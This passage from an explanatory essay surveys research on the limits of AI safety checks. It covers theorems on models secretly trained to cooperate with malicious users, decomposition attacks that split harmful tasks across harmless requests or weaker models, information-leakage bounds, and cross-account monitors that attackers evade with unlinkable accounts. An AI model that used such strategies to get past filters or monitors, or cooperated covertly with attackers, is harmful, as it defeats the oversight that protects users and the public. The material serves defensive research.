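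The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any ordinary model behaves like it. The proof also doesn't estimate how much effort an ordinary attacker would need to get past an ordinary checker. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that stole over $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to claim that a wrapper is provably safe, but it isn't evidence about how often wrappers fail.

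Two further theorems matter more to operators who download altered models. They show that if a model cooperates with malicious users through a cryptographic key, even an input checker with far more computing power than the model can fail. Such cooperation seems unlikely in a model from an established developer, but many abliterated models come from strangers, who could in principle have secretly trained them to cooperate this way. An operator who abliterates the developer's original weights avoids that risk.

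An operator can also avoid the main theorem's limit by using a checker as large as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a checker could use it in place of the untrusted model. The objection is weaker here, because an aligned model might refuse to write a murder scene but approve one when asked to judge it. The operator would then have a reason to run both models, though this would cost much more. The theorem also doesn't rule out a probe on the model's activations, because the probe uses the model's own computation, but such a probe might still fail.

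An output check can still catch a recognisable answer to a disguised request. But Ball and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that for every model there is another whose harmful answers no efficient checker can tell from the first model's answers. This holds even for checkers that use more computing power than the model.

That theorem defines harm by a standard that neither the model nor the checker has access to, such as what happens when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that checking outputs is trivial when harm is easy to determine. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. The limit therefore matters more for long plans and complicated code than for openly harmful text.

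### Harmless requests that add up

People can split a harmful task into harmless requests without a contrived model or cryptography. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe a case from a threat report in which people used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any honest applicant might, so a checker that sees only one such exchange has no reason to block it.

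The person combining the answers may also have a second model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable, aligned model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one that would comply. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4. These models are old, and another of the weaker models, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24 percent of the time alone. But the aligned model never had to produce anything harmful, so better refusal training would not have stopped the combination.

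An operator loses nothing by serving an unaligned model if every piece of a split question looks harmless, but the pieces often still look suspicious. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 multiple-choice biology questions chosen because aligned models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly and 18.7 percent with the best jailbreak. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6 percent, although some of those answers could be lucky guesses. With the standard way of splitting, which scored 45.3 percent, GPT-5 answered only 48 percent of the pieces. An unaligned model would probably have answered more of them, leaving the checker to block the suspicious ones.

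A service can also reveal dangerous information without ever giving a forbidden answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the right answer to a harmful question:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker gives the right answer before and after using the service. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

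If each reply leaks at most ε on average, k replies leak at most k × ε, plus an amount for replies that reveal more together than separately. Even without that extra amount, guaranteeing a total of at most 1 over 100 requests means limiting each reply to 0.01. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that meets such a limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. It gives the real answer with probability

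t = ε / (the most that any single reply could leak)

If the worst reply could leak 0.5, t is 2 percent, so honest users would get answers to only one in fifty of the questions the defence covers. A more general proof shows that any defence that meets the limit restricts what honest users can learn when it overlaps with what an attacker wants to know.

These are guarantees against the worst case, so a service without them may leak much less. But a small experiment suggests that ordinary filters don't prevent the leakage. With Llama Guard 3 checking both requests and answers, an attacker using Mistral 7B gained 0.95 on biology questions by splitting them and 0.43 with a jailbreak method. Splitting also set off fewer flags, an average of 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the same attacker gained 0.48 by splitting and 0.32 with the jailbreak, a difference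 that could be due to chance.

### Monitoring across requests

A monitor that sees many requests together can detect a pattern that no single exchange contains. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one that works across accounts and described it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor scores each request for suspicion, groups it with similar requests from other users, and calls a language model to review a group when enough evidence accumulates. It adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

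The monitor was only somewhat better than one that judged each conversation separately. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 65.8 percent of attacks spread over several accounts, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary monitor. Both refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations, or about 14,700 in a million. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and the earlier example of a service with a million requests had about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. An attack also counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it, even if the attacker had already received other parts.

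Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked how well any such monitor could do if attackers can open accounts that the service can't connect. Their ideal monitor sees every request and knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. It doesn't know who will combine the answers. If attackers and honest users both arrive through new accounts and each request gets one attempt, the lowest possible success rate on the least protected task is

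attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is the number of harmless requests the monitor refuses, counting only those that ask for the same things as the pieces of an attack. D is the number of these requests it would have to refuse to stop every task. In the paper's data, D was 1,998 of 11,393 such requests, or 17.5 percent. Refusing 1 percent of the 11,393 would therefore leave attack success at 94 percent, even with the ideal monitor.

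Stopping attacks is easier when honest users return through accounts that the monitor can recognise. In that case, the monitor could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8 percent of the matching harmless requests. But at a 1 percent refusal rate, attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time if the attacker could try each piece twice, and 92 percent of the time with sixteen tries.

Real monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues allowed them to refuse at most 1 percent of the matching harmless requests and 0.5 percent of other traffic. On unfamiliar kinds of task, every monitor that stayed within those limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. One of these monitors, adapted from the one Brown and colleagues built, blocked nothing.

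The two studies simulated services with different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web tasks, among which an attack can stand out. Sun and colleagues added thousands of harmless requests for the same functions that the attacker needed. A real service probably gets some of both, but neither study measured the mix in real traffic.

An operator might also accept a looser limit. If the matching requests were 1 percent of all harmless traffic, refusing 17.5 percent of them would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall false refusal rate. But the refusals would fall heavily on one group of users, such as programmers. The operator would also have to know in advance which tasks to protect, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance.

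Sun and colleagues say their result would not apply if there were evidence linking accounts to people, or a real cost for each new account. If an attacker needs four pieces and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of passing, the chance of getting all four is (1 − 0.5ᴿ)⁴, where R is the number of tries allowed per piece. It rises from 6 percent with one try to 88 percent with five. With five tries allowed and a new $20 account needed for every attempt, the attacker spends about $155 on average. That might deter a curious individual, but not an organised group.

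The attacker also has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, as Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023, although Jones and colleagues later had a weak model do much of this. Failed attempts can also help the operator. Six people with full knowledge of how Brown and colleagues' monitor worked spent two months attacking it. The monitor got better at flagging even ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because the attackers used similar wording across accounts.
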